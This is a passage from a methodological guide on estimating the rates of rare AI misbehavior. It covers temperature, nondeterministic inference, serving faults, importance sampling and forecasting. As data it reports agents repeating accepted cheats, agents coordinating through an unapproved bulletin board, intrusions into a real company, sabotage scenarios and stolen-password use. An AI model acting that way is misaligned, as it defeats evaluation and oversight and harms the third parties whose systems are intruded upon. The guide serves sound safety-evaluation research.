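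In such a network, one early cheat can produce dozens of later ones, so the independent unit is the network. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between its members, 256 agents would provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. Wiping the shared record between tasks may not restore independence if the same agents continue. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, and 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

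Researchers should check that their runs were separate. In July 2026, as Faisal recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working alone sent one another over 70,000 messages through an unapproved bulletin board. Of the seven Claude runs behind Anthropic's four intrusions, four were of the same exercise, and in all four Claude mistook the same real company for its fictional target. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left the accounts that Claude found inside that company's system.

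### Which scenarios the rate describes

A random sample supports conclusions about the population it came from, but that population is hard to define for handwritten scenarios. Miller calls it hypothetical, infinite and unseen. At best it consists of the scenarios that the same team would have written next by the same method. The formulas above let a laboratory generalize to those scenarios, which may be what matters for comparing two versions of a model, but not to the situations in which the model will be used.

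To estimate a rate for real use, the laboratory needs to draw its variants from real situations, such as a random sample of tasks from a company's logs. Where privacy or cost rules that out, it can weight its results by how common each type of situation is in use. If only one in 100 impossible tasks in real use has a deadline, instead of one in ten, the rate in the example falls to 0.01%. This correction works only if the laboratory knows that deadlines matter and has recorded which variants have them.

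Searching for scenarios that elicit misbehavior narrows the population further. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario largely against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for a version that would elicit sabotage from it. Anthropic likewise used 12 scenarios that had elicited biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other existing models. A newer model may do better on such a set partly because the scenarios were chosen for older models' failures.

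A laboratory can separate tuning scenarios from measuring the rate. It tunes scenarios for as long as it likes, then writes down the resulting recipe (which features every variant must have, which may vary, and who or what writes the variants). It then uses the recipe to produce a new batch that nobody has tried on any model, and calculates the rate from all the variants in that batch and no others.

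## Experiments on temperature and inference nondeterminism

Two laboratories can run the same scenarios on the same model and still measure different rates, because the rate also depends on how the serving software picks tokens. At each step, the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score yᵢ, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, write with temperature T as

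pᵢ = e^(yᵢ/T) / (e^(y₁/T) + e^(y₂/T) + … + e^(y_N/T)),

where N is the size of the vocabulary. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the denominator:

pᵢ/pⱼ = e^((yᵢ − yⱼ)/T) = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises the T = 1 odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. Suppose a single token decides whether an agent uses a stolen password, and only two tokens are plausible. If the harmful one has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at T = 1, its odds are 1 to 999. At T = 0.7, they fall to 1 to 999^(1/0.7), or about 1 to 19,000.

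| Temperature | Probability of the harmful token | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 0.7 | 1 in 19,000 | about 58,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 101 | 301 |
| 2 | 1 in 33 (3%) | 97 |

If the incident happened at temperature T = 1 and a laboratory reruns it 3,000 times at T = 0.7, the laboratory has a 14% chance of seeing the behavior again. T = 0 means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so would never pick the less probable harmful one.

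Two other common settings can remove the behavior. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. With a top-p of 0.9, the safe token in the example is the only one in the set at every temperature in the table, so the harmful token will never appear, however many runs are made.

### From one token to a whole run

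A run contains thousands of token choices, so a behavior's overall rate may not follow the two-token pattern. The table shows four ways a behavior could have a rate of about 1 in 1,000 at T = 1.

| How the behavior arises | Rate at T = 0.5 | Rate at T = 1 | Rate at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 33 |
| Ten even choices that must all go the same way | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
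| 100 separate chances of 1 in 100,000 each | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4 |
| A website outage in 1 of 600 runs, then a 60% choice | 1 in 870 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,090 |

In the last case the behavior is rare because the outage is rare, and misbehavior is the model's most likely response to it. Lowering the temperature makes that response even more likely, so the rate goes up. With greedy decoding it would reach 1 in 600.

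High temperatures also damage the rest of the run. Suppose the best next token has a probability of 99% at T = 1, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At T = 2, the best token's probability falls to 3%. The agent would write gibberish and probably never get far enough to find a password.

The elicitation probability depends on the distribution from which the software samples. Temperature changes that distribution, so a rate measured at another temperature is a different quantity. A researcher without the token probabilities usually cannot tell which row of the table applies, and therefore cannot convert one rate into the other. Raising the temperature may still help find candidate behaviors, as long as the researcher measures their rates at the original temperature.

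Models also differ in how strongly temperature affects them. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers agreed. For Llama-3-8B, the share of consistent questions was 53% at T = 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1, and accuracy fell from 59% to 43%. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the share went from 98% to 96% to 94%, and accuracy stayed at 80.5%. A correction derived from one model could therefore be badly wrong for another. The larger model's consistency is also weak evidence about rare answers, since ten repeats have only about a 10% chance of including an answer with a probability of 1%.

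### Why temperature zero still gives varying outputs

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, even though it involves no random choice. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, while adding the two small numbers first gives 101. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

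Many engineers blame the chip's parallel cores, which may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is mostly wrong for language models. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results down to the last bit. The order of addition does change between requests, but for a different reason:

1. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and passes them through the model together, as a batch.
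2. For each request, the chip has to add up long lists of numbers. When the batch is large, each core can take whole lists and add every one of them from beginning to end.
3. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle. The software then splits each list among several cores and adds up their subtotals, which is faster but changes the order of addition.
4. A request's logits therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrived with it. The user can neither see nor control this.
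5. If two tokens are almost tied, the slight difference can decide which one comes first. Greedy decoding then takes a different token, and everything after it continues from a different text.

A computation is *batch-invariant* if the result for each request does not depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to change three operations to achieve this, including normalization and matrix multiplication. Normalization, which rescales the numbers between layers, only needs to keep each list of numbers on one core, even if this leaves other cores idle. Matrix multiplication uses the same procedure for all batch sizes, which makes it about 20% slower than the standard library.

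Attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens, was the hardest operation to make consistent, because the software has to split the list of earlier tokens when a text is long. The solution was to fix the size of the pieces instead of their number. A list of 1,000 tokens is then split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing. The software must also lay out stored and new tokens in the same way, so that the result is the same whether the server reads a prompt all at once or in parts.

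To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the texts gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical.

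Making inference deterministic slowed the server. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. Thinking Machines Lab had put little work into speed, so these 2025 figures probably overstate how much determinism must slow a server.

The 8 in 1,000 measures how often rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens ranked first, so it is not the rate of a rare behavior. Rounding could reverse the two tokens only because their probabilities were almost equal. Among samples at T = 1 that chose one of the two, the second answer's share would therefore have been close to 50%, compared with its 0.8% rate under greedy decoding.

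### How much the outputs vary

Atil and colleagues made one of the first systematic measurements of inference nondeterminism. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each. They ran every task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

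The wording varied much more than the answers. With worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6% of the questions in a logic task, but used identical wording for only 37%. On college mathematics, it gave the same answer in every run to half of the questions and used identical wording for none. Grading for a behavior is like comparing answers rather than wording, so outputs can differ in nearly every run without much change in the measured rate.

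Longer outputs were less stable. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own chips without the usual speed optimizations, its outputs were the same every time, which is consistent with the batching explanation.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, with batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 requests. In each setting they ran ten test questions 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts diverged. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible near 0 and 1. It grew with batch size but hardly depended on the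 model or the chip.

The softmax formula explains this pattern. If rounding changes the gap between a token's logit and its rival's by a small amount Δz, the token's probability changes by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p)Δz.

A change of 0.1 in a token's logit moves a 50% probability by 2.5 percentage points. It moves a 0.1% probability by only 0.01 points, but that is a tenth of the probability. Fu and colleagues found that logits vary about equally at all probabilities, so the probabilities of rare tokens vary at least as much, in relative terms, as those of common ones.

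This has little effect on a measured rate as long as the changes are random. If Δz is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, the average probability of a rare token rises by about 0.5%, which is much smaller than the 10% relative error that remains even after 100,000 runs of a 1-in-1,000 behavior. By contrast, lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.7 divides a 1-in-1,000 token probability by 19.

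A change that always goes in the same direction is more serious. If a behavior needs ten unlikely tokens, and different hardware or software raises the logit gap for each by 0.1, the rate rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Fu and colleagues compared the spread of probabilities on each chip, which does not show whether the average probability differs between chips. They also used only single chips, fairly small models and ordinary exam questions.

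Long agent runs are much harder to repeat exactly than short replies. Suppose rounding flips a greedy choice at one token in 10,000. A reply of 1,000 tokens then has about a 10% chance of containing a flip, and an agent run of 100,000 tokens is almost certain to contain one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one flip can change a tool call and then the rest of the run. At temperatures above zero, rounding adds little to the randomness from sampling, so it should rarely bias an estimated rate of misbehavior. But an exact replay of a long incident is unlikely on an ordinary server.

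### Whether inference should be deterministic

Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers should remove these differences rather than treat them as harmless noise. As part of its evidence, it reports that a model's reward collapsed partway through training when the software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities. Making the probabilities bitwise identical prevented the collapse, but so did a statistical correction for the mismatch.

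Nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that developers should make the construction of AI systems reproducible bit for bit. Outsiders could then verify that the stated inputs produce the published system.

Batch-invariant software helps researchers study a rare incident mainly by letting them replay it. If the misbehavior occurs in 1 run in 1,000, and the company uses this software and has recorded the random choices and tool responses of the run that went wrong, researchers can reproduce the behavior with one replay instead of thousands of new runs. They can also change a single sentence in the prompt and know that no other input changed. However, they cannot use a replay to estimate how often the behavior occurs.

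Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference hides rare failures. If the greedy output for a prompt is safe, a greedy test measures zero risk, however much probability the model gives to harmful outputs. If that probability is 1%, someone who draws 16 samples has a 15% chance of seeing at least one harmful output. This argument doesn't depend on data, and although they also present attack success rates for several models, they describe these as simulations, so the rates don't show how much greedy testing underestimates risk in real models.

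The argument is a sound criticism of greedy decoding, but batch-invariant software works just as well at T = 1, with a different stream of random numbers for each run. Ten thousand such runs would sample the model's distribution properly, and researchers could still replay any one of them. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept deterministic modes for debugging. They also distinguish bitwise determinism from distributional reproducibility, in which individual outputs differ but the frequencies of outcomes stay the same. Measuring a reproduction rate requires only distributional reproducibility.

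The claim that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk goes too far. It holds when one unlikely token decides the outcome, as in the password example, but greedy tests can also overestimate risk. Suppose an agent makes seven decisions in a row, and at each one the harmful option has a probability of 40% and two safe options have 30% each. At T = 1, the agent takes the harmful option all seven times in 1 run in 610, while under greedy decoding it does so in every run.

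Joshi and colleagues also compare one greedy output with eight sampled ones, so part of the gap comes from the number of tries. The sampling they recommend as more realistic uses a top-p of 0.9, which would completely exclude the harmful token in the password example, as greedy decoding does.

Deterministic software has no statistical advantage over an ordinary server for estimating a rate. At the slowdown that Thinking Machines Lab measured, from 26 to 42 seconds, a machine would complete only about 1,850 deterministic runs in the time it takes to complete 2,995 ordinary ones. A laboratory that wants a rate should use its machine time for ordinary sampling at the field temperature, and use deterministic software, if it has it, to analyze the runs in which the model misbehaves. Greedy tests are a poor substitute for either ordinary sampling or deterministic analysis.

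### Repeats that are not independent samples

Greedy decoding on batch-invariant software produces the same output every time, so a thousand runs of one prompt count as a single observation. On an ordinary server the outputs differ, but only after rounding reverses a near tie between tokens. In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 replies shared their first 102 tokens, so a behavior decided in that stretch would have appeared in every run or in none. If 3,000 greedy runs show no misbehavior, the rule of three can at best put an upper bound on the greedy rate under that server's usual loads, not on the rate at T = 1.

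Fixed seeds cause the same problem at higher temperatures. To sample a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random sequence. In the password example, it might pick the harmful token whenever the number is below 0.001. The seed determines the whole sequence, so the output is also fixed if the model, input, decoder and numerical conditions stay the same, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. If a laboratory sets the seed to 42 for every run, either all 1,000 runs will show the behavior or, far more probably, none will. The correlation between runs is then 1, and the effective sample size is one. Rounding differences change the chosen token only when the draw falls very close to a boundary between two tokens.

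Every run therefore needs its own seed. Reusing seeds 1 to 100 in each scenario variant does less harm because the runs within a variant stay independent, but runs of similar variants may start out alike.

Some services may also store a reply and return it when the same request arrives again. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because these might contain undisclosed caches. Counting distinct outputs is a simple check. At T = 1, nearly all long replies should differ, so a batch of 1,000 runs with only 80 distinct texts would mean something is wrong.

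### When the serving system is at fault

Small rounding differences are part of normal operation, but servers can also malfunction. InfoQ (2025) reported on Anthropic's account of three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, and the symptoms differed by platform.

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
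- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the generation of tokens. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A compiler bug disturbed the step that finds the most probable tokens. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The second fault is the most relevant to rare behavior, because it sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An unofficial summary, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, gives the example of Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English replies, and adds that the fault did not affect third-party platforms. A researcher who saw a corrupted reply on Anthropic's own service could not have reproduced it on one of those platforms, even with the same model, prompt and temperature.

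Suppose 1% of runs land on faulty servers, where the agent misbehaves 10% of the time, and that elsewhere it misbehaves once in 10,000 runs. The field rate is

1% × 10% + 99% × 0.01% ≈ 0.11%,

and the faulty servers cause nine tenths of it. Once the company has repaired them, a laboratory will measure 0.01%. Its 3,000 reruns will have only a 26% chance of showing the behavior at all, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the incident was a fluke or that their scenario lacks some important feature.

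Faults also make runs resemble one another. According to the same summary, the misrouting was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. If an agent made 200 requests and each had an independent 1% chance of misrouting, 87% of runs would contain at least one misrouted request. With sticky routing, about 1% of runs would be misrouted almost throughout and the rest hardly at all. Researchers comparing two models should alternate between them run by run, so that a temporary fault affects both.

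Experimenters should also record the time of every run, because developers may identify the models affected by a problem long after it occurs. Anthropic's public status notice *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models on September 12. Anyone who had tested Opus 3 in the preceding weeks needed dated records to know which results to discard.

### Settings to record and match

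Published studies often omit information needed to repeat them. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 18 studies that used OpenAI's models. They could rerun only five, and could not fully reproduce the results of any.

The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's account of where variation enters an agent's run.

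| Layer | What to record | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, number format, date | Use the same version; the name alone may cover several |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, output limit | Copy the values from the field |
| Random numbers | The seed of each run, if the service allows one | Use a new seed for every run, and an old one only for replay |
| Serving | Provider, chip, software version, time of each run | Use the same provider; spread runs over several days |
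| Input | The full text the model received, including hidden instructions, tool descriptions and memory | Replay the stored text |
| Agent software | Rules for reading the model's output, retries, time limits | Use the same version |
| Surroundings | Every tool response, plus the state of files and websites | Restore a snapshot or simulate the tools |

A seed controls only the random draws, and only if the rest of the computation is the same. Fixing it does not prevent a website from changing or determine which server handles a request. Some providers return a code that identifies the serving setup. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI does this but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs.

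Researchers who cannot match every condition should match the model version and sampling settings first. A wrong temperature can change a misbehavior rate by a factor of 19 or more, and a wrong top-p can reduce it to zero, whereas ordinary rounding noise barely affects it. Researchers should match the software that assembles the input and samples the output just as carefully, because OpenAI found that a mismatch there had distorted its own measured rates.

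Researchers sometimes don't know the sampling temperature at which an incident occurred, for instance when a user reports a transcript from someone else's product. They can then run the scenario at two or three plausible temperatures. They should report the rate at each temperature separately, because a pooled rate would not describe the model's behavior at any setting people use.

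## Experiments on estimating rare rates with fewer runs

A researcher who simply repeats an input needs about 30,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behavior at least once, so few people try this on more than a handful of inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues came close to that scale for 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse. They sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five small open-weight models at temperature 1, almost 16 million answers in all, without using jailbreaks. A model grader decided which answers were harmful.

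| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers were harmful for five requests. With 10,000 samples, the number rose to about 230.

Counting requests with at least one harmful answer magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one clean answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model were perfectly safe. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate. Only 17.9% of requests had a flagged answer, so even if every flag was false, the grader wrongly flagged only about one answer in 50,000. At that error rate, most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74% must be real.

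Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated elicitation probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates for the same request were 0.02% and 45%.

The size of these jumps is uncertain. 10,000 samples are too few to check an estimate of 1 in 8 million, and the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. But direct sampling confirmed that wording matters a great deal. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. So researchers who paraphrase an incident's prompt instead of copying it may be measuring a very different probability.

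### Importance sampling

Most of those 16 million answers were refusals, which provide very little information about a rare behavior. *Importance sampling* makes the behavior more common in the sample. The researcher draws outputs from a *proposal model* that misbehaves more often than the model under study (the *target*), then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

Let P(o) be the probability that the target produces output o, and Q(o) the probability that the proposal does. As before, B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(o)B(o) over all possible outputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o) gives

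p = Σ P(o)B(o) = Σ Q(o) · [P(o)/Q(o)] · B(o).

The right-hand side is the average of [P(o)/Q(o)]B(o) over outputs drawn from the proposal. The researcher can therefore draw k outputs from the proposal, give each a weight w(o) = P(o)/Q(o), and compute

p̂ = [w(o₁)B(o₁) + w(o₂)B(o₂) + … + w(oₖ)B(oₖ)] / k.

This estimate is unbiased (its expected value is p) as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target can.

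Suppose the target uses a stolen password 0.1% of the time and the proposal does so 20% of the time, always in the same words. Each harmful output then has a weight of 0.1%/20% = 0.005. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 100 will be harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.005 / 500 = 0.1%, with a relative error of about 9%. Sampling directly from the target would take about 125,000 samples to reach the same precision, or 250 times as many.

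#### How a few large weights ruin the estimate

Now suppose the target is equally likely to misuse the password by logging in at once or by writing a script that logs in later. The proposal logs in at once far more often than the target but almost never writes the script.

| Output | Target | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in at once | 0.05% | 20% | 0.0025 |
| Writes a script | 0.05% | 0.001% | 50 |
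| Leaves the password alone | 99.9% | 80% | not used |

The method is still unbiased, since 20% × 0.0025 + 0.001% × 50 = 0.1%. But 500 samples have only a 0.5% chance of including a script. In the other 99.5% of experiments, the estimate is about 0.05%, half the true rate. When a script is included, it adds 50/500 to the estimate, raising it to about 10%, a hundred times the true rate.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. A researcher whose sample contains no script sees about 100 harmful outputs with identical small weights and calculates a relative error of 9%. The resulting confidence interval is narrow but excludes the true rate. Very low importance-sampling estimates, such as the 1 in 8 million above, could also be wrong, because the proposal may have missed the way the target usually misbehaves.

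A common precaution is to draw a tenth of the samples from the target distribution itself, so that no weight can exceed 10. In the example, this limits how much one script can distort the estimate, but 500 samples still have only a 3% chance of including a script.

### What importance sampling saved

The best possible proposal would produce only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the target does. Its probabilities would be P(o)B(o)/p, so every weight would equal p and a single sample would give the exact answer. Building it would require already knowing p, but a practical proposal should come close to it by producing harmful outputs often, and of the kinds the target would produce.

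Angell and colleagues used modified copies of the target model as proposals. They found that stronger modifications produced more harmful outputs but moved the copy further from the target, which made the importance weights more uneven. They therefore tried many settings on a tenth of the requests, chose the one that best matched the target's own harmful outputs, and used that proposal for all requests.

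The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000, where 500 direct samples would have a 5% chance of producing even one instance of the misbehavior. The method also worked for two milder faults, flattering the user and making up facts, on 20 questions each. It was never less accurate than direct sampling, and it helped most where the fault was rarest.

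The evidence for the method's accuracy is much weaker for behaviors with a probability near 1 in 10,000 than for those near 1 in 100. At 1 in 10,000, the benchmark of 10,000 direct samples contains one harmful answer on average, so its own relative error is about 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the benchmark contained no harmful answers.

Two conditions limit where the method works. To calculate a weight, the researcher needs the probability of the same text under both models, at the temperature and top-p used in the field. And the outputs must be short enough, or the two models similar enough, to keep the weights stable. A model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a whole output is a product:

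w(o) = [P(o₁)/Q(o₁)] × [P(o₂)/Q(o₂)] × … × [P(o_T)/Q(o_T)],

where oₜ is now the t-th token and each probability depends on the tokens before it. Small differences multiply. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical token is about 10% more or less likely under one model than under the other. The number of samples needed for a given precision then grows by a factor of about e^(0.01T). That is 2.7 for 100 tokens, 150 for 500 tokens and 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. The 250-fold saving in the password example would be gone after about 550 tokens.

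Length matters less if the models differ at only a few tokens. Angell and colleagues tuned, among other settings, the point at which the target took over from the proposal. After that point, every ratio is exactly 1, however long the output gets.

### Forecasting from the ten highest probabilities

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples per input, but a deployed model may receive millions of different inputs. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast the largest elicitation probability among a large number of inputs from a much smaller set. It has four steps:

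1. Draw m inputs and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of inputs that score at least as high, and fit a straight line ln S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs expected in deployment. The forecast score is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

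For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 inputs the line passes through a probability of 1 in a million for the top 1% and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. In powers of ten, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight in ψ, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in inputs.

| Number of inputs | Forecast of the largest elicitation probability |
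|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 inputs once each would probably not see the behavior, but according to the forecast, a million inputs will include one that produces it on about one try in 15.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The largest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three families of distributions. One of them, the Gumbel, has an upper tail that shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues argue informally for expecting a Gumbel here, by analogy with how models improve with more training, but a particular set of inputs may not follow it.

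#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on up to 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used two versions of Claude and the two base models behind them. Their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 86% of the time.

Across all the evaluation and deployment sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Even if all of that 72% were off by a full factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 on average. The method fits a line to only ten points, so one unusual request in the evaluation set can tilt it. Forecasts were more accurate with larger evaluation sets. They were also more accurate than those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve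 to all the scores. The simpler method had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the ten-point line.

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the model but ignores every other way of conveying the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each request and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, though they reached no further than 10,000 requests. When no request in the evaluation set had a probability above 50% but a later one did, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

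Another experiment tested for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. On single questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. Combining answers to ten questions into one measure largely eliminated this advantage. Choosing a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question is also very different from taking that action in an agent session.

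All these forecasts assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the evaluation set. If users change how they ask, or attackers adapt to the model, the forecasts no longer apply.

#### Replacing the shortcut

Importance sampling can supply the probabilities that Jones and colleagues found too expensive to measure. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer for 7,725 reworded requests, and used a random 30% of them to predict the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability is at most τ, then the chance that n new inputs include at least one above τ is

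1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of inputs exceed a probability of 10%, 100 new inputs have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions closely matched the results for the remaining requests.

This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues took F directly from the evaluation set and fitted no tail, so their formula gives zero for any threshold above the highest probability already seen. The new requests were also similar to the old ones, because the 25 rewordings of each request were split at random and nearly every request must have had rewordings in both groups. Combining importance-sampled probabilities with the ten-point line would allow forecasts for much larger deployments, but errors in the ten highest estimates would carry directly into the forecast.

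### Searching for the inputs that fail

Another way to save runs is to sample inputs unevenly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem. They fed random strings of tokens to tiny models with one, two or four layers, used greedy decoding, and asked how often a particular token would come out. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 passes through the model.

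The experiments compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the token and weighted them by how likely they were under the original distribution. Activation extrapolation used only ordinary inputs. Its main version recorded the model's internal activations on those inputs, split each into two parts, and recombined the parts as if they were independent. This turned n real activations into n² artificial ones, a few of which would produce the token. Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both were more accurate than plain sampling.

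Wu and Hilton think methods that don't search could still be useful. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can work back to the input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input produces it is easy to estimate, because the codes behave like random numbers. A model could likewise have a failure that no search finds.

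In Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead adapted *splitting*, which estimates a rare event's probability by multiplying the chances of successive steps, as in the earlier example of an agent that first finds a password and then uses it. They applied it to the model's activations, raising the target token's score one level at a time.

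Splitting did best or tied when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate. A safety team that worries mainly about missing a danger might reasonably prefer the recombination method even though it is less accurate, but the team should treat the result as a cautious estimate, not the actual rate.

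#### Measuring very high reliability

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., ICML 2026) applied uneven sampling of inputs to ordinary language models. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Measuring that failure rate directly with a relative error of 10% takes 10 million trials.

Researchers generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, occurred in versions that used the fraction 2/7.

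The researchers began by drawing all values equally often. After each of ten rounds, they shifted the probabilities toward values that had appeared in failures. They then weighted each result by its input's probability under equal sampling, divided by its probability under the sampling they used. Both probabilities come from their own sampling plan, so the method needs no token probabilities. One of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is available only as a commercial service.

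The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on one problem, but most were between 1-fold and 10-fold. The 156-fold figure depended on defining failure by a majority vote over 16 answers to the same question. With a vote over 8 answers, the saving on that problem was about threefold.

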